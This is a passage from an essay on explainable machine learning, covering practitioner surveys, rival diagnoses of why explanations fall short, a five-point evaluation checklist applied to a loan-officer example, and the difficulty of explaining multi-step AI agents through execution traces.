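The researchers also checked papers from two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language processing. User studies were more common there, at 19% and 20%, but formal definitions were even rarer. The researchers left out conferences on human-computer interaction, a field where user studies are more common and which produced several of the experiments on over-reliance. The figures therefore cover machine-learning research, not all research on explanations.

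### What organisations use

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods. Fifteen of them (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had difficulty explaining the results to end users. Thirteen struggled to fit the methods into their existing work. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented and 16 because it was popular, while 10 cited rigorous research. The most common way of checking an explanation was to compare it with expert knowledge, which tests whether it is plausible rather than faithful to the model. Eight respondents had not checked their explanations at all.

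Only three respondents (8.8%) named regulatory compliance as a goal. This is weak evidence about banks, because 24 of the 34 worked at universities. The respondents were also volunteers, and the sample is too small for detailed comparisons. Another nine people who used only interpretable models answered the same questions, and three of them did not know how to check an explanation's quality either.

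*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about 50 people in about 30 organisations. Roughly 30 of those people described how their organisations had used explanations. Most of the explanations went to the engineers who had built the model. One organisation helped financial institutions explain their credit models with SHAP. Risk analysts reviewed the explanations before launch and loan officers could see them, but the institutions did not yet show them to applicants.

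Interviewees gave practical reasons for keeping explanations within their organizations. Experts often disagreed with the explanations, some methods were too slow, and some risked exposing personal data. An insurer had wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the method took too long to run and kept returning the same few highly unusual drivers for everyone.

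The organisations also judged explanations by measures with no clear connection to their users. Explanations of a loan-repayment model went to loan officers but were tested for completeness, meaning whether the contributions add up correctly. Both attributions of the applicant's refusal pass this test, so it cannot show which would help an officer more. No interviewee reported using global explanations, so their organisations had no such method for answering "When do you fail?", a question from DARPA's slides.

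Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, which promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanations than most organisations. In the 2026 survey, 17 of the 34 respondents said their explanations were meant for experts outside machine learning and 10 said they were for non-experts, but those audiences may never have received them. The survey was also not a follow-up, so the two sources cannot show whether practice has changed.

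Hoffman examined the explanation systems themselves. According to Afroogh and colleagues, he started from 165 articles and kept 34 systems, published between 2019 and 2021, that actually generated explanations. He sorted what they offered into seven categories:

- basic features of the input
- examples of success
- examples of failure
- the AI's reasoning
- diagnosis of failures
- exploration by the user
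- interactive adaptation, a two-way exchange between user and system

Interactive adaptation helped people understand a system the most, but developers used it the least. Afroogh and colleagues take this as a sign that the ambition to explain black boxes is itself the problem. It is at least as good a reason to build more interactive explanations.

### Rival diagnoses

One diagnosis is that nobody has said who an explanation is for or what it should achieve. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation, and a researcher told them that explainability sometimes became a box to tick. The methods are vague too. With LIME, for example, someone must decide how far the altered copies of a case may differ from the original, but Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that the method does not define what this choice means for the explanation.

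In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) see the mismatch between methods and needs as greatest when engineers hand a model over to its users. The engineers supply a ranked list of inputs and think they have explained the model. The users want to know whether the data is reliable in all conditions, or what would happen if they intervened. Paterakis and colleagues collected 112 such questions and report that existing tools leave important gaps. They propose explaining the data, the design of the analysis and the quality checks as well as the output.

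Another proposed reason for the gap is that researchers cannot tell when an explanation works. Shymanski and colleagues object to the common practice of comparing an explanation with no explanation, and recommend comparing it with an empty one instead. In their chess experiment, satisfaction ratings did not distinguish useful explanations from empty ones, so such ratings are not enough either.

Explanations may also fail because people cannot act on them. Suppose a loan officer learns that a score depends on a missed payment that may have been recorded in error, but her software only lets her approve or refuse the loan. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that designers should specify what each person may change after seeing an explanation, and how that change reaches the model. The officer might correct the record, overrule the score or report a bad rule to the engineers, who could retrain the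 model. Research on human-computer interaction has found that explaining a system without giving people any control over it can frustrate them.

A simpler explanation is that incentives favor new methods. User studies cost more and take longer, and Moshkovitz and colleagues want conference reviewers to treat a well-defined problem or a good evaluation as a contribution in its own right. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The 77% figure for new methods would suggest distorted incentives only if it were lower in healthier fields, and Moshkovitz and colleagues did not compare explainability with other branches of machine learning.

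Afroogh and colleagues reject all these remedies for ordinary users because they think nobody can explain a black box. They would have experts verify its outputs instead. If the obstacle is a missing purpose, measure, action or incentive, a team that had all four should be able to produce useful explanations of a neural network, but if Afroogh and colleagues are right, even that team should fail, however well it works.

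The maze experiments do not settle the question, because the highlighted route that helped people was part of a simulated AI's answer and did not explain how a network had found it.

A bank could test the prediction by giving several such teams two equally accurate models, a neural network and an interpretable model. Each team would design explanations of both for loan officers. The officers would then decide on old applications, using either the explanations or only the model's score and a list of the kinds of applicant for which the model is wrong. If several teams' explanations of the interpretable model led to better decisions than the score and list, and no team's explanations of the network did, Afroogh and colleagues' diagnosis would look right. If explanations of neither model did better, the difficulty would lie in the task or in explanation generally.

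### Whether theory can wait

Some researchers expect explainability to develop as deep learning did, with working methods coming before theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject the comparison. They argue that trial and error worked in deep learning because better predictions were a clear sign of progress, and that explanation research has no such sign.

They also consider the objections that existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on and that quick experiments would help practitioners sooner. They answer that by foundations they mean stating goals and tests that any future method would have to meet, not proving theorems about existing methods. They accept that quick work can be useful, but think that without such goals much of it will not lead to progress.

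Their reply about deep learning is a stronger argument for better measures than for better definitions. With a reliable test, researchers could improve explanations by trial and error without agreeing on what an explanation is. Image recognition had such a test in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, because counting correct labels came close to measuring what people wanted. No collection of loan applications comes with the correct explanations attached, and the loan officer and the applicant would want different explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues list an equivalent of ImageNet among the field's open problems but do not want a single benchmark for every purpose, so it would have to be a set of tests for different tasks.

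### The checklist and the loan officer

Moshkovitz and colleagues make their demands concrete with a five-point checklist for explainability papers. The table applies it to an imaginary paper that proposes an attribution chart for loan officers.

| Point | Would fail | Could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | The chart makes the score understandable | The chart helps loan officers find wrong inputs |
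| Falsifiable claim | The chart gives officers insight | Officers find more wrong inputs with the chart than with the score alone |
| Faithfulness | The chart looks sensible to experts | Engineers have checked the chart's figures by changing inputs and running the model again |
| Application | The chart builds trust | An officer who finds a wrong input can correct it and get a new score |
| Evaluation in context | The chart does well on an automatic measure | Loan officers have tried the chart on real applications |

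Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five points, but say researchers have met each one somewhere. They praise work on counterfactuals for stating its aim precisely, and criticise work that promises "human-understandable concepts" without saying what counts as a concept. On falsifiable claims, they cite Nauta and colleagues, who found in a review that one in three papers offered only anecdotes as evidence.

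A definition also has to specify whom it serves. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, includes a chart for choosing explanation methods under the EU's AI Act. The chart links four roles to their likely purposes, and those purposes to six properties, of which faithfulness always matters. For an applicant who wants a different decision, it adds that the explanation should be easy to understand and suggest something to do. For a bank that wants to check decisions against its own expertise, it adds that the explanation should be stable under small changes and comparable with what experts know.

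The scheme is a reasonable starting point, but Krutský and colleagues built it from earlier lists and legal categories and did not test it on anyone. It also has no separate role for the loan officer. She works for the deployer, but she didn't choose the model, and what she needs to know about one application may differ from what her managers needed to know before they bought the model.

### Checking a measure against people

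Testing every new chart on loan officers would be slow and expensive, so researchers prefer automatic measures, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that researchers first show that a measure predicts how well people do a particular task. Until then, claims such as "short explanations are better" are only hypotheses.

Suppose the bank's model uses 20 inputs. The bank takes 100 old applications, puts one wrong input in each of 20 of them, and prepares five displays. Separate groups of loan officers then look for the errors, each group using a different display.

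| Display | Inputs shown | Errors visible in the display (of 20) | Errors officers catch (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Two largest contributions | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Four largest contributions | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Eight largest contributions | 8 | 15 | 11 |
| All inputs | 20 | 20 | 9 |

Shortness is a bad measure for this task, because the rank correlation between a display's shortness and the number of errors caught is −0.9. The number of visible errors is a much better measure, with a correlation of 0.9. A computer can count visible errors, so the bank could use that count to discard poor displays before recruiting any officers.

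The bank should still test the best candidates on people. With only five displays, randomly ordered results would give a correlation of 0.9 or more one time in 24. The measure also fails at its highest values, since officers catch fewer errors with all 20 inputs than with eight, presumably because they stop reading carefully. Engineers told to maximise the number of visible errors would always show all 20. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise regard validated measures as a cheaper complement to user studies rather than a replacement.

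A measure is also valid only for the task used to validate it. For example, the counterfactual explanation that ranked last here might rank first in a test of whether applicants know how to qualify next time.

### No fixed task and many steps

The checklist can be used only if somebody can state the task. A general-purpose language model may write a poem for one person and assess a loan for the next. Krutský and colleagues accept that their scheme can cover such a model only once someone puts it to a specific use. A bank that used the model to assess loans would have to decide what its loan officers need to know, but the model's developer, which may be another company, controls access to the internals needed to produce the explanation.

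AI agents add a further difficulty because they act in many steps. *From Features to Actions* (2026) contrasts a model that turns one input into one output with an agent that repeatedly observes, reasons and acts, and whose success depends on the whole sequence. Suppose a bank's agent reads an applicant's payslip, looks up her payments, calculates her score, consults the lending rules and writes to her. If it looked up the wrong customer, explaining how it worded the letter would not reveal the mistake. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds questions about who divided the goal into parts, which tools the agents called, and how several agents coordinated. It concludes that post-hoc techniques designed for a single model's predictions do not readily transfer to agents.

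Small uncertainties also add up over many steps. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the whole sequence has only a 67% chance of being right. Yet showing people every step may not help. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's agent mode displays so many actions as they happen that users may become less willing to supervise, although they can pause the agent or take over the browser. The paper suggests that agents may need to discuss the goal with users more before starting, and that statements of uncertainty can be useful even after the work is done.

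Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, try to turn an agent's log into a form ordinary users can read. They note that earlier work on such logs mainly served developers looking for faults, the same pattern Bhatt and colleagues found with older models. Their program splits the user's goal into requirements. At each step, it checks whether the agent acts as though a requirement has been met, compares this with the evidence in the log, and then writes a summary.

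In the loan example, one requirement might be to confirm that the applicant was responsible for her missed payment. The program would label this requirement "ungrounded" if the agent carried on without checking, or "missed external evidence" if the agent found the bank's failed transfer but still treated the question as open. These labels could direct a loan officer to one step out of 20.

However, the program accepts the agent's own notes as evidence. If the agent had merely written that the applicant was at fault, the program would label the requirement "self grounded" and count the agent's behaviour as consistent with the evidence. An officer would have to know to be suspicious of this label. The explanation is also faithful only to the log, which records what the agent did and wrote but not what happened inside the model.

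Vineis and colleagues tested the program on 548 logs of agents answering questions. For 32 of them, people also built the step-by-step record by hand. Under strict marking, the program's records matched on average 90% of the hand-made ones for one type of agent and 64% for another. A language model that filled in the same form in one step matched under 8% for the first type. A language model asked to summarise the log directly produced no summary in 18.1% of cases, even after 20 attempts, partly because some logs were too long for the free service the researchers used.

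Both people and a language model rated the program's summaries as more faithful and complete than direct summaries. Vineis and colleagues did not test whether the summaries helped anyone supervise an agent, so their evaluation would not fully satisfy the checklist's last point.

### Studies that could answer the open questions

Researchers could test whether summaries of an agent's work help people supervise it. They could insert mistakes into some of the agent's loan cases and give each group of officers either the full log, a direct summary or a summary with labels. They would then count the mistakes each group caught and the sound cases it wrongly rejected, and measure how long it took. They could also vary the number of steps to find out when reading the full log stops being practical.

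*How should practitioners choose a method's settings?* For LIME, researchers could collect the changes that officers and applicants ask about, such as €200 more income, and run the model to see their effects. They could then test which settings produce explanations that best predict those effects. If the best settings differed for officers' and applicants' questions, no single default would be best for both.

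A bank could test whether explanations are more useful when people can act on them by randomly dividing its branches into three groups. The first would get only explanations, the second would also get the power to correct inputs and report bad rules, and the third would get those powers without explanations. After a year, auditors could count how many decisions in each group still rested on wrong inputs or bad rules. If the branches with only the powers did as well as those with both, the benefit would come from the powers rather than the explanations.

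A conference could test whether incentives hold the field back by reserving some places for papers that define a problem or test existing methods on users, and choosing at random among those that reviewers judged good enough. Several years later, researchers could check whether the chosen papers had led other teams to run more user studies than those not chosen. Papers not chosen would often be published elsewhere, so the study might underestimate the effect.

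*Which definition of an explanation should researchers adopt?* Researchers could compare definitions by their usefulness, although no experiment can settle what a word ought to mean. They could give two groups different definitions, have both build explanations for the same officers, and compare the officers' decisions. If both groups built the same explanations, the choice of definition would give designers no guidance.
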